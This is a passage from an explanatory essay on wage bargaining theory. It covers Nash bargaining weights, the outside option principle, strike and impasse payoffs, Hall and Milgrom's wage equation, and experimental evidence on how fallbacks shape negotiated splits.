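The worker in the last row has nothing left over if she doesn't get the job. She accepts 93 less than the worker in the first row for the same work, though neither has a better alternative job than the other. Savings would make a breakdown in talks less frightening and let her wait longer without borrowing.

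An economist who sees only the wage cannot tell whether the worker was impatient or afraid of risk, and the two descriptions can be mathematically equivalent. A worker who discounts her gain at 12% a year makes the same choices between sums paid at different dates as one who discounts the cube root of her gain at 4%. Under the second description, both sides discount at 4%, and the symmetric Nash rule maximises the cube root of her gain multiplied by the employer's gain. She again gains 150, at a wage of 550. Whether a worker has a small weight or a strongly curved utility function is therefore partly a choice of notation. Binmore and colleagues make this point in general terms and warn against reading too much into the asymmetric form.

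### Is the weight only a name for what we can't explain?

Nash's theory replaced the vague idea of "bargaining ability" with preferences and fallbacks. Critics of the bargaining weight β argue that it brings bargaining ability back. An economist observes a wage, estimates the job's productivity and the fallbacks, and treats whatever share is left over as the worker's power. Because β was inferred from the wage, saying that the wage is low because β is low explains nothing. Skillman objects that Nash's conditions offer little guidance about what determines either the weights or the threat point.

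Suppose the wage is 580. If the worker's fallback is 400, she gains 180, which is 30% of the surplus of 600, so β is 0.3. But if losing this job would mean months without work, her fallback might be only 160. She then gains 420, which is half of a surplus of 840, so β is ½. An economist who assumed the first fallback would conclude that she bargains badly, while one who assumed the second would conclude that she has poor alternatives. The wage alone doesn't show which of them is right.

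They could tell whether β is 0.3 or ½ by watching how the wage responds when productivity or the worker's fallback changes. If the job becomes more productive by 100, the wage should rise by 30 at β = 0.3 and by 50 at β = ½. If her fallback improves by 100, the wage should rise by 70 or 50, respectively. But this works only if β stays the same. If the fallback rises from 400 to 500 and the wage doesn't move, someone defending the formula can always say that β has fallen from 0.3 to 0.16.

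Córdoba, Isojärvi and Li (2023) note in *Endogenous Bargaining Power and Declining Labor Compensation Share* that bargaining weights are constant in standard search models, while recent evidence indicates that they vary over time and between groups. This variation makes the problem harder unless a theory also specifies when and why the weight should change.

Economists often cite the 1986 result, which ties bargaining weights to patience, as their reason for using unequal weights. Anbarci and Sun point out that this is inconsistent, because the same economists usually assume, for simplicity, that workers and firms discount the future at the same rate, and with equal rates the result gives equal weights.

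Anbarci and Sun derive the asymmetric Nash solution from a short game. The worker makes a proposal, and the employer either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal and chooses a probability p that the talks continue. If they continue, the worker chooses between the counter-proposal and a reduced version of her own proposal. The reduced version is p times her original proposal if β = ½, and p³ times if β = ¼. If p is 0.9, she can therefore claim 90% of her original proposal in the first case but only 73% in the second. However, the exponent that produces β comes from the rules of the game, and we would still need to know why real negotiations should have that exponent.

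A more promising answer is to derive the weights from market conditions that economists can measure separately. Skillman (2022) does this in *The Nash bargaining solution in labor market analysis*, using a model in which workers and firms meet, bargain and may go on to meet others. The model provides a foundation for the asymmetric Nash solution when outside options depend on the market, but the weights respond to outside market conditions only if one side's chances of finding another partner are relatively high. *Search While You Bargain* also rejects fixed weights. In its model, both sides may keep looking for alternatives while they negotiate, and their shares depend on labour-market tightness, the number of vacancies per jobseeker.

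If these models are right, a shortage of workers may raise the wage through both the fallback and the weight. An economist who holds β constant would then attribute the whole increase to the fallback. Unlike a freely chosen β, these models can be tested, because they tie the weight to observable hiring conditions.

Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, observe that estimating the weights in an asymmetric Nash formula is by far the most common way to measure bargaining power from data. The formula leaves out the process of negotiation, so it is hard to tell from the weights how much of a side's power comes from, say, a veto or the right to move first. They instead measure power by how much the outcome would change if a player wanted something else.

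*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) shows that five conditions lead to a single measure of bargaining power. A player has a power of 0 if his or her preferences never affect the outcome, and a power of 1 if the outcome is always what it would be if everyone shared those preferences. With two players, a player's power is the loss he or she would suffer from bargaining with the other's preferences, divided by the loss he or she would suffer if both players went from sharing his or her preferences to sharing the other's.

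The worker who earns 550 gains 150. She would gain nothing if she, like the employer, wanted the employer to have everything, and 600 if both wanted her to have everything. Her power is therefore 150/600, or a quarter, the same as her share.

But a player can expect a large share without having any power. In one of their examples, two players divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first player automatically gets the whole cake. Otherwise, the second player proposes to keep all of it, and the first player accepts. The first player expects 90% of the cake but has a power of zero, because that player's preferences don't affect the outcome. By the same measure, the second player has a power of 1, despite expecting only 10%. Similarly, a worker might earn a high wage because a law sets it, without having any influence over it.

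Görlach and Motz acknowledge arguments for measuring power by shares as well. Their measure also requires a full model of the negotiation, including who can make offers and what each side wants. An economist with only wage records lacks such a model, and so cannot use the measure to tell whether the wage of 580 came from a weak bargainer or a poor fallback.

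## Which fallback counts: leaving, or holding out?

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that in wage disputes the masters "can hold out much longer" than the workmen. He thought a manufacturer or merchant could generally live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workmen could not last a week without employment and few could last a month. Smith allowed that in the long run a master might need his workman as much as the workman needed him, but said the workman's need was more urgent.

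Smith compared what the two sides live on while a dispute continues, which can be very different from what they would get by walking away. A weaver might have a decent job waiting in the next town and still be unable to last a fortnight without wages. This difference has not shown up in the running example so far, because the worker had 400 a week both during the talks and if they failed.

Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two sides can end up without a deal:

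- One side leaves for good, to take another job or hire someone else. What it gets by doing so is its outside option.
- An outside event ends the talks, for example because head office cancels the post.
- The dispute simply goes on, and each side lives on its impasse payoff, such as strike pay or sales from inventory.

They add that economists commonly ignore these differences when they model wage negotiations and use the outside options as the threat point. In the running example, that mistake can make the predicted wage wrong by 200 a week.

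### When a better job elsewhere changes nothing

Suppose the job yields 1,000 a week, the worker and the employer are equally patient, and neither has any income until they settle. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, they split the 1,000 evenly, at a wage of 500, if offers follow each other quickly.

Now suppose the worker could also take another job at 400 a week, but only by ending the talks. The wage stays at 500, because she would never take that job. If the employer makes her a poor offer, she can refuse it and propose about 500, which the employer will accept, so leaving would cost her 100 a week. The employer knows this and ignores any threat to leave. The usual formula gives a wage of 700 instead, because it treats the 400 as her fallback.

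If the other job pays 600, she would leave for it, so the employer has to match it. The employer doesn't have to pay more, because at 600 she no longer gains by leaving. Her only way to push for 650 is to delay, which by itself would bring her only 500. The wage is therefore 600, whereas the usual formula gives 800.

Under the outside option principle, an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than its holder would get by continuing to bargain, in which case the holder gets exactly what the option is worth. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle against the usual formula in *An Outside Option Experiment* and found that the principle predicted laboratory outcomes well.

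| Worker's other job | Wage by the usual formula | Wage by the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| 200 | 600 | 500 |
| 400 | 700 | 500 |
| 600 | 800 | 600 |
| 800 | 900 | 800 |

Under the usual formula, every extra pound in the other job adds 50p to the wage. Under the principle, it adds nothing until the other job pays 500, and a full pound after that. Higher productivity, by contrast, raises the wage when the other job pays little, but not when it pays well. If the job's yield rose to 1,100, a worker with no alternative would earn 550 instead of 500, but one with a 600 job elsewhere would still earn 600. An economist who averaged over many workers, some with good alternatives and some without, could easily find that wages rise by around 50p for each extra pound in the other job, and take this as support for the usual formula.

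The cut-off is half the job's output only because the two sides are equally strong. A worker with a bargaining weight of 0.1 could get only 100 by holding out. An outside job paying 400 is much better than that, so it sets her wage at 400, and each extra pound it paid would raise her wage by a pound. Under the usual formula, each extra pound would add 90p, so the principle makes outside jobs matter slightly more for weak bargainers.

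### What each side lives on during a dispute

Impasse payoffs do belong in Nash's formula. Binmore and colleagues write that when a union and an employer bargain over a wage during a strike, the threat point should be what each receives while the strike lasts. With equal weights, the wage is then

w = ½(p + i_w − i_f),

where i_w and i_f are the weekly impasse payoffs of the worker and the firm. A worker who gets 200 a week from relatives during the dispute can hold out for 600. If she has nothing and the employer makes 300 a week by selling off stock, holding out would bring her only 350. An employer that earns nothing and still pays 100 a week for an idle workshop would have to offer her 550.

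The same job can be an outside option for one worker and impasse income for another. Cramton and Tracy, in *Unions Bargaining and Strikes*, assume that strikers who can find other work during the strike earn the non-union wage, while the rest depend on unemployment insurance, welfare or strike benefits. The worker in the example can hold out for 700 if she can do the 400 job during the talks and drop it when they succeed, but she gets 500 if she has to give up on the talks to take it.

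If a jobseeker draws unemployment benefit during the talks, it is impasse income (income received while holding out) as well as an outside option. The outside option principle alone therefore can't explain why Austrian wages hardly responded to higher benefits.

Impasse income often runs out. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, analysed a union whose members receive strike pay for a limited time. Suppose they get 300 a week each and could leave for jobs at 600. If the strike pay lasted forever, they could hold out for 650, and the other jobs would be irrelevant. Once it stops, they could hold out only for 500, so from then on the employer has to match the 600. Both sides can see this coming, and they settle at once on

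650 × (1 − e^(−rT)) + 600 × e^(−rT),

where T is the number of years the strike pay would last and r is the discount rate.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, half a year of strike pay gives a wage of about 601, and even ten years gives only 620. The outside jobs largely determine the wage, even though the workers could get more than 600 while their strike pay lasts. Strike pay has little effect because Barth's bargainers are dividing all future income from the jobs, and a few months are a small part of that. If the outside jobs paid less than 500, they would again make no difference.

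*Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* studies disputes in which the employer has private information, and also finds that the settlement depends mostly on each side's long-run threats. These may be stronger or weaker than the early ones, since strikers find temporary work and employers train replacements. So Smith's workman who can last a month is not in a much better position than one who can last a week, unless a month is long enough to change what happens afterwards.

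### When the job may disappear during the talks

A worker who would never choose to leave for a job paying 400 may still end up in it if the firm cancels her post. Her outside job can therefore affect the wage in a second way.

Binmore and colleagues show how to include it. If neither side has any income during the talks, each side's threat-point payoff is

λb / (λ + ρ),

where b is what it would have after a breakdown, and λ and ρ are again the yearly breakdown rate and that side's discount rate. The fraction accounts for the wait, because in an endless dispute the breakdown would come sooner or later, and a later one is worth less today. Suppose both sides discount at 5% a year, and a breakdown would leave the worker with 400 and the employer with nothing.

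| Average time until an outside event ends the talks | Worker's threat-point payoff | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 500 |
| 20 years | 200 | 600 |
| 1 year | 381 | 690 |
| 1 month | 398 | 699 |

Even a risk of one breakdown every twenty years on average moves the wage from 500 to 600, halfway to the 700 that the usual formula gives. Patient bargainers lose so little by waiting that a slight risk of losing the job matters as much to them as the delay. The outside option principle in its pure form therefore holds only when the two sides are practically certain to stay together.

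For some unions and employers, holding out is nearly the only fallback that counts. In *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, Hall and Milgrom (2007) give the example of General Motors and the United Auto Workers, the main union of American car workers. The union doesn't seriously consider having its members resign for good, and the company doesn't consider dismissing them all. Each side considers what a stoppage would cost both of them. Hall and Milgrom conclude that a law making it more expensive for General Motors to dismiss its workforce during a stoppage should have no effect on wages.

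### Hall and Milgrom's wage equation

Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom apply the same reasoning to negotiations over a new job. Once a jobseeker and an employer find that they suit each other, both would lose by parting, so either side's only credible threat is to delay.

They measure everything as a present value over time. W is the wages from the job and P its output. U is the value of being unemployed and looking for work, and V is the value of the worker's career after this job ends. In the standard search model, the wage is

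W = βP + (1 − β)(U − V).

This is the weighted average from earlier, with U − V as the fallback. We subtract V because the worker will have that later career even if she takes the job.

In Hall and Milgrom's version, the two sides alternate offers, one a day. Each day without agreement is worth z to the worker, who doesn't have to work, and costs the employer k. There is also a probability λ that the job disappears, which sends the worker back to unemployment. The employer's offer and the worker's counter-offer turn out almost the same. If conditions in the labour market stay constant, their average is

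W = ½ [P − V + (1 + r)/(r + λ) × (λU + (1 − λ)(z + k))],

where r is the daily interest rate. If λ is 1, any refusal ends the talks, and the equation becomes the standard one with equal weights. If λ is 0, U drops out altogether. In between, U affects the wage only through the chance that the job disappears, and the rest of the threat comes from z and k, which Hall and Milgrom hold constant in good times and bad.

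These are the values they choose:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a day without work (z) | 71% of a day's output | Research on labour supply and household spending |
| Employer's cost of a day's delay (k) | About a quarter of a day's output | Makes average unemployment 5.5% |
| Daily chance that the job disappears during talks (λ) | 0.55% | Makes unemployment fluctuate as much as they want to explain |
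| Daily chance that an existing job ends | 0.14% | US data on separations, about 3% a month |
| Daily cost of keeping a post open | 43% of a day's pay | Recruiting costs that employers reported |

They then calculate how much the wage changes when the output of all jobs changes. Wages absorb 93% of the change in the standard model, with the worker's weight at 0.54, and 69% in their own model. The next table breaks down each response by source. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

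| Source of the wage response | Standard model | Hall and Milgrom |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the job itself | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Value of being unemployed | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Value of the later career | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Total | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Most of the difference comes from the value of being unemployed. When productivity falls everywhere, other jobs pay less too, so unemployment becomes less attractive. In the standard model, this immediately weakens the worker's bargaining position. In Hall and Milgrom's model, she can still hold out, and a day of holding out is worth as much to her as before.

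With their value of λ, a job opportunity lasts about 180 working days on average. By the earlier table, that is short enough for the outside market to count almost fully. Its influence is still limited, largely because booms and slumps pass. If the worker held out now, she would probably not be back in the market for months, and conditions might be different by then. With their values, the equation implies that a permanent improvement in jobseekers' prospects would raise the wage about four fifths as much as in the standard model, but in their simulated booms and slumps the labour market moves the wage only about half as much.

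### Why this matters for unemployment

In 2005 the economist Robert Shimer pointed out that the standard model cannot explain why unemployment rises and falls so much. Between 1951 and 2003, American unemployment varied around its trend by about 19% and labour productivity by only 2%. In the model, small changes in productivity cause only small changes in unemployment, because wages absorb nearly all of them. Employers then gain about as much from a new worker in a slump as in a boom, so they have little reason to recruit less.

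Hall and Milgrom's figures show how much unemployment depends on how far wages fall when output does. A typical job yields 636 days' worth of output, of which the employer pays 627 in wages and keeps 9, just enough to cover the cost of recruiting. If output falls by 1%, or 6.4 days, and wages absorb 93% of the fall, the employer still keeps about 8.6 days. Employers recruit slightly less, and unemployment eventually rises from 5.5% to 5.8%. If wages absorb 69%, the employer keeps only 7 days, over a fifth less than before, and unemployment rises to about 6.9%.

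Hall and Milgrom try to explain only the fluctuations that follow productivity, which they put at 0.68 of the total 1.5 percentage points. The standard model produces about a quarter of that part. Their model produces all of it, but only because they chose λ to match it. The match is therefore no evidence that people really bargain this way.

A better test is how much new workers' wages fall when unemployment rises. Hall and Milgrom cite a survey by Pissarides, who found that most estimates are close to a 3% fall for each percentage point rise in unemployment. Hall and Milgrom's model gives 2.5%, while the standard model gives 11%.

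But a model by Marcus Hagedorn and Iourii Manovskii, which keeps the standard form of bargaining, also gives 2.5% once Hall and Milgrom adjust its values to produce the same fluctuations in unemployment. In that version, not working is worth 93% of a day's output and the worker's bargaining weight is 0.19. Workers then hardly care whether they have a job, and wages follow productivity less closely. Hall and Milgrom object that such workers would respond to pay more than twice as strongly as research on labour supply finds. That seems a good reason to prefer their explanation to Hagedorn and Manovskii's, but it doesn't show whether their own values for delay and breakdown are right.

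### How much depends on the cost and risk of delay

The value of λ is the easiest to doubt. Hall and Milgrom say they know little about it, except that a job should be at least as likely to disappear during the talks as after an agreement. A higher value would make wages follow the labour market more closely and unemployment fluctuate less. Few employers would keep an ordinary job offer open for 180 working days, so the true value for most new workers is probably higher than theirs.

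Hall and Milgrom hold the employer's cost of delay constant, although they suggest that it might be the cost of idle equipment. In *A Note on the Unemployment Volatility Puzzle*, Wang argues that this cost should instead rise in a boom, when each machine produces more and firms install more of them. From 1950 to 2017, American capital per employee fluctuated 1.77 times as much as labour productivity.

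Wang built a similar model and compared a constant cost of delay with one that rises and falls in proportion to productivity. A 1% rise in productivity raises wages by 0.76% with the constant cost and by 0.97% with the varying cost, which also shrinks fluctuations in unemployment by about 85%. The varying cost makes each day of delay more expensive for the employer in a boom, so the worker can hold out for a higher wage. Even a cost that varies half as much as productivity removes around 40% of the fluctuations.

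Wages can follow productivity closely even when the worker's outside option has little influence. Hall and Milgrom's result requires both a credible threat of delay and a delay that costs about the same in good times and bad.

Whether Wang's criticism succeeds depends on what the cost consists of. Hall and Milgrom also suggest it could be the effort of preparing a counter-offer, about $37 for a worker who produces $160 a day. That effort would probably vary less over the business cycle than the cost of idle machines. The question is hard to settle by observation because, in their model, the employer incurs this cost only after two refusals, and the two sides agree on the first offer.

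### Who can leave, and when

The outside option principle also depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the version above, a bargainer can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues think this describes ordinary face-to-face bargaining. Avner Shaked considered telephone markets, where a trader can hang up as soon as the other side says no, and so can present an offer as final.

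Suppose the worker can leave only at that moment. A job at 400 still makes no difference, because after a refusal she would do better to wait for the employer's next offer. But with a job at 600, any wage from 600 to almost 1,000 can be an equilibrium. If the employer believes she will leave as soon as it refuses, it will accept almost any wage that leaves it some profit. If it believes she will stay for its next offer, it can hold her to about 600. Shaked's analysis allows either belief. Binmore and colleagues also worried that Harsanyi and Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

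In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) explains that if the side making an offer can leave after a refusal, the other side's threat to delay is effectively empty. Whoever makes the first offer should then do much better, and Sloof's experiments supported this after allowing for participants who disliked unequal outcomes. This fits an employer who makes a final offer with another candidate ready. If the employer can bind itself to a single offer, the worker's outside option alone sets the least the employer has to pay. Hall and Milgrom doubt that employers can easily refuse to consider a counter-offer, but they found no research on how employers and jobseekers agree on pay.

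The rules matter even more when a second employer is interested. Hall and Milgrom argue that a worker gains nothing by breaking off talks to start again with an identical employer, because she would reach the same wage there a day later. But if the two employers openly bid against each other, she would get the whole output of the job. They think such bidding is uncommon, partly because an employer usually can't check what a rival has offered.

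Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, study a seller who negotiates with one buyer at a time. If their formula is applied to a worker with two patient potential employers, her wage is the larger of half her output in the better job and all her output in the other. She earns 500 if the jobs yield 1,000 and 400, and 800 if they yield 1,000 and 800. If both jobs yield 1,000, she earns the full 1,000, whereas she would earn 500 under Hall and Milgrom's argument about switching. She talks to only one employer at a time in both analyses, so the rules for changing partners can double her wage.

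Skillman defends the common practice of using outside options as threat points, at least for labour markets as a whole. He accepts that the two usual justifications for Nash's formula, impatience and the risk of breakdown, don't support this practice. But both justifications apply to a single pair of bargainers, with the value of leaving taken as given, whereas in a market that value depends on everyone else's bargains. In Skillman's matching model, which allows for this dependence, Nash's formula with outside options in the threat point correctly describes wages. The 2020 version of his paper limits this result to a steady state, in which market conditions no longer change, so the result is compatible with Hall and Milgrom's claim that wages respond weakly to a temporary slump.

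## Do people in experiments divide money as the theory predicts?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set how much money two people have to share and what each gets if they fail to agree, amounts they can seldom observe outside the laboratory. A better fallback usually raises a person's share, as Nash's rule predicts, but by less than the rule predicts, because many people are drawn to an equal split.

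### Equal shares, with a floor

Experimenters call the usual wage formula "split the difference" and the outside option principle "deal-me-out". Under deal-me-out, the two sides share the total equally unless one could get more by leaving. In the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, where people took turns making offers, deal-me-out predicted the deals better than split the difference did.

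The bargainers may have reasoned strategically and ignored threats that weren't credible, or they may have wanted equal shares and departed from them only when someone would have done better by leaving. Both explanations predict much the same deals, so it is hard to choose between them from this experiment alone.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, removed the fixed order of offers. In their experiment, 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, almost all of them students, played the owners of chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned them real money, and could chat and make any offers they liked. If they didn't agree, each got fewer hens. Each could see what any deal would earn the other. The table shows three of the twelve set-ups, with the first and second farmers' incomes in euro cents or yen.

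| Whose hens lay more eggs? | Fallbacks | Nash | Deal-me-out | Equal incomes | Deals that left someone below their fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 and 30 | 105 and 45 | 90 and 60 | 75 and 75 | 21% |
| First farmer's | 180 and 30 | 210 and 45 | 180 and 60 | 100 and 100 | 52% |
| Second farmer's | 30 and 60 | 75 and 150 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | None |

In the second row, the first farmer could have earned 180 by turning down every offer. Yet 52% of the deals left one farmer with less than they would have earned without a deal, often because the pair had split the money equally.

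In the third row, Nash's rule gives each farmer 75 hens, as if all the hens were equally productive, because changing the units of a side's payoff doesn't change the split. But participants with more productive hens tended to accept fewer of them, which brought the two incomes closer together.

Across all twelve set-ups, equal incomes were the most common agreement, and the deal-me-out rule's predictions were closest to the deals on average. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted the deals poorly. But equal splits became rare when they would have cost one side 62% or more of its fallback.

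Strategic reasoning doesn't explain why deal-me-out did so well here. The farmers lost nothing by waiting and received their fallbacks when time ran out, so the threat point should have included those fallbacks. A more likely explanation is that people wanted equal incomes and treated the fallback as a rough minimum, which may also explain part of the 1989 result. Strategy still matters to some extent, since people in Sloof's experiments who could leave right after a refusal got better deals.

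People can only equalise incomes they know about. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs divide lottery tickets, which gave each person a chance of winning their own prize. If the prizes are £5 and £15, Nash's rule gives each person half the tickets, because when the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, a person values tickets in proportion to their number, whatever their attitude to risk. To equalise expected winnings, the person with the £5 prize would need three quarters of the tickets. Navarro and Veszteg report that early experiments of this kind found a bias towards equality, which seemed to depend on what the bargainers knew about each other's payoffs.

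### How far a better fallback moves the deal

In the wage formula, an extra pound on the worker's fallback changes the wage by 1 − β pounds, and an extra pound on the employer's fallback changes it by β pounds. The sizes of these two effects add up to one pound whatever the bargaining weight β is, so researchers can test the formula without knowing β.

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) randomly drew new fallbacks, the amounts each side gets without a deal, in each round. These ranged from 5% to 45% of the money. Among pairs who exchanged offers freely, an extra pound in a player's own fallback raised that player's payoff by about 30p, and an extra pound in the other side's fallback lowered it by about 30p. Together, these effects were 60% of the predicted total. Other pairs played the Nash demand game, in which each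 side makes a single demand without seeing the other's, and both get only their fallbacks if the demands add up to more than the money available. Their response was about 40% of the prediction. It was just as weak in late rounds as in early ones, and moderate changes in the stakes made no difference.

An unequal bargaining weight can't explain the shortfall, because the two effects should add up to a pound for any β. Risk aversion can't explain it either, because its standard forms leave the total at a pound or raise it.

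In their next experiment, *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made people earn their fallbacks. They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, and gave each pair £10 to divide. Before bargaining, participants spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback. One member of each pair got shorter strings and so usually earned the higher fallback. In about a quarter of pairs, that person's fallback was above £5, so an equal split would have paid them less than failing to agree.

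The next table shows how strongly agreements responded to the two fallbacks, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| Way of bargaining | Both fallbacks below £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Two minutes of free offers | 68% | 87% |

With free offers and one fallback above £5, the response did not differ significantly from the full 100%. Equal splits made up 42% of free-offer agreements when both fallbacks were below £5, and 8% when one was above £5.

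Deal-me-out also predicts a full response when one fallback is above half, because the stronger side then gets exactly its fallback, so the 87% doesn't support Nash's rule in particular. When that fallback is below half, deal-me-out predicts no response, so the 68% fits neither rule.

Other experiments have found similar results. Anbarci and Feltovich cite one by Kahn and Murnighan (1993), who varied patience, the risk of breakdown and outside options in alternating-offers games. Outcomes moved by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure. If wages behaved like the free-offer deals, an extra 100 a week in a worker's fallback would raise her wage by about 30, instead of the 50 the formula gives at equal weights.

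### Lopsided weights from random roles

If the bargaining weight reflects a lasting strength of one side, it should be close to one half when researchers assign the roles at random. Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026), in *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, found estimates far from one half. Their 290 participants, recruited at an American university, negotiated over what share of a startup the entrepreneur would keep if an investor put in 200. The startup had a 20% chance of multiplying the money by 11 and otherwise returned the 200, so it was worth 600 on average. Without a deal, the investor kept the 200 and the entrepreneur got either nothing or 160.

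When there is one investor and the entrepreneur has no fallback, the surplus is 400. Nash's symmetric rule gives the entrepreneur half of that, which is a third of the company. In other sessions, two investors each supplied half the money.

| Investors | Entrepreneur's fallback | Predicted share for the entrepreneur | Average share in fully funded deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 33% | 43% |
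| One | 160 | 47% | 48% |
| Two | 0 | 47% | 35% |
| Two | 160 | 57% | 34% |

With one investor, the fallback of 160 raised the entrepreneur's share by 5 percentage points, while the theory predicted 13. Each extra unit of fallback increased the entrepreneur's payoff by about 0.19 units, less than in the free-offer games above.

Bargaining weights of 0.645 for the entrepreneur and 0.355 for the investor best fit the single-investor deals. Kagan and colleagues think this is because people often aimed to own half the company each, although the investor had 200 at stake. The average deals fit this explanation. An entrepreneur without a fallback gained about 260 out of a surplus of 400, or 65%, while one with a fallback of 160 gained 130 out of 240, or 54%. A preference for equal ownership can therefore look like a bargaining weight, but that weight changes whenever the fallback changes.

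With two investors, the best-fitting bargaining weight for the investors is 1, which would mean the entrepreneurs had no power. The model behind this estimate assumes that if talks with one investor fail, the deal with the other still stands, which should make it easy for the entrepreneur to walk away from either. When Kagan and colleagues assumed instead that losing one investor meant losing both, the investors' weight fell to 0.462, close to an equal 0.5, and the model fitted better. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the model assumes about the entrepreneur's fallback, even though the experimenters set every payoff.

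Two investors are more like two employers competing for one worker if either can supply the whole 200. In separate sessions with this setup and 96 more participants, entrepreneurs without a fallback kept 50% of the company on average, more than with a single investor. Those with a fallback of 160 kept 43%, less than with a single investor. Entrepreneurs would keep 67% if the two investors competed until neither gained anything. Even when one investor supplied the whole 200 and the other nothing, entrepreneurs averaged only 56% without a fallback and 52% with one.

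### Who pays for risk?

In 1988, J. Keith Murnighan, Alvin Roth and Françoise Schoumaker tested whether more risk-averse bargainers get less. They found some support for this prediction, but risk aversion had a weak effect compared with focal points, which are divisions such as 50–50 that stand out to both sides.

Bargainers may also fail to get full compensation for taking on a risk. Kagan and colleagues tried a second contract under which the investor got the 200 back before the entrepreneur received anything. Under Nash's rule, a risk-neutral entrepreneur dealing with one investor should get a share large enough to leave expected income unchanged. Entrepreneurs without a fallback got no more than their earlier share, while the share of those with one rose from 48% to 52%. Because entrepreneurs now received nothing if the startup failed, these shares imply that their average income fell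 from about 260 to 190 without a fallback and from about 290 to 230 with one.

### Fairness, focal points and earned power

People may favor equal splits because they seem fair or because they make it easier to coordinate. In the Nash demand game, both sides lose the deal if they ask for too much, and half is the easiest demand to guess. People responded least to their fallbacks in that game, as one would expect if they used the equal split to coordinate. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) also links equal splits to strategic difficulty, in experiments where people divided money by vote.

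An experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues (2001), which Anbarci and Feltovich describe, shows that people can treat an exactly equal split differently from a nearly equal one. One person could demand either 85% of the money or a smaller share, which was 45%, 50% or 55% depending on the session. People demanded 85% much less often when the smaller share was exactly 50%. Someone who only wanted to avoid large inequalities would hardly care whether the smaller share was 50% or 55%.

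But coordination can't explain why a farmer with a fallback of 180 would settle for 100. Fairness, or reluctance to look greedy in the chat, seems a better explanation. The farmers' failed negotiations also support this. In 64% of them, the farmer with the lower fallback refused to earn less than their partner, even when the partner's first offer was above that fallback.

People also disagree about what is fair, and their views usually favor themselves. In the startup experiment, the entrepreneurs thought on average that a neutral arbitrator would give them 52% of the company, while the investors thought the entrepreneurs would get 39%.

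Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, asked 114 students to choose a rule before they knew how strong their position would be. The better performer in a computer task then got the larger fallback, and the pair's combined fallbacks, multiplied by a random factor, became the sum to divide. With fallbacks of 400 and 100 and a total of 2,000, for example, the three rules on offer gave these payoffs:

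| Rule | Stronger side | Weaker side | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Equal gain (the Nash outcome) | 1,150 | 850 | 40% |
| In proportion to fallbacks | 1,600 | 400 | 35% |

When two people had chosen the same rule, either could still insist on negotiating. Among people who had chosen equal division, 67% of those with the highest fallback insisted, and none of those with the three lowest fallbacks did. Among people who had chosen proportional shares, about 90% of those with the lowest fallback insisted, and none of those with the two highest fallbacks did.

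In 52% of the deals that pairs reached through free offers, the split was closer to equal gain than to either of the other two rules. This is the most favourable result for Nash's rule among these experiments, but it has two weaknesses. Equal gain always lay between the other two rules, so it was also the obvious compromise. And each person's fallback was also their contribution to the joint sum. Contributing more is a reason to get a larger share, but a worker with a good offer from another firm hasn't contributed more by having that offer.

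Earning a fallback, rather than getting it at random, seems to matter less than one might expect. Anbarci and Feltovich found responses broadly similar to those in their earlier experiment with random fallbacks, though the two experiments differed in other ways. They also cite a direct comparison by Feltovich (2017), in which earning the fallback produced a small but statistically significant increase in the response. In a 1985 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, telling participants that using a strong position was acceptable mattered more than having them earn it. This may be relevant to wages because a company's negotiator usually has a duty to get a good deal for the company.

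### From the laboratory to wages

These participants bargained over small sums. In Aberdeen, people with the harder task earned about £13 on average and those with the easier one about £19, for a session of around an hour and a half. Insisting on an equal split there might cost someone a pound or two, whereas giving up 100 a week in a salary negotiation costs over 5,000 a year. Moderate changes in stakes made no difference in the 2013 experiment, but the stakes were always far below a year's pay.

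Most participants were also students bargaining with other students, so they had little reason to think they deserved less than the other side. Navarro and Veszteg deliberately cast both sides as farmers of equal standing. A job applicant and a personnel manager are less alike, and the manager doesn't personally keep what the company saves. But people in the startup experiment were also drawn to the equal split, even though their roles were quite different, so unequal roles alone may not remove its appeal.

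The largest difference between these recent experiments and wage negotiations is probably what the two sides know. Participants in the experiments knew the total, or its odds, and both fallbacks. Job applicants seldom know how much a job is worth to the employer, so they cannot tell which wage would be an equal split. If the equality bias depends on such knowledge, as the early experiments suggest, it should be weaker in wage negotiations, and wages may follow fallbacks more closely than the laboratory deals did. But workers often know roughly what their colleagues earn and may treat that as the fair wage instead, a comparison that experiments with one pair and one sum of money leave out.

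## What changes when workers bargain as a union?

A worker who bargains alone can threaten only to leave, while a union can threaten to withdraw the whole workforce at once. A full walkout usually costs the employer more per worker, because no staff remain to cover the work, as they could if one person left.

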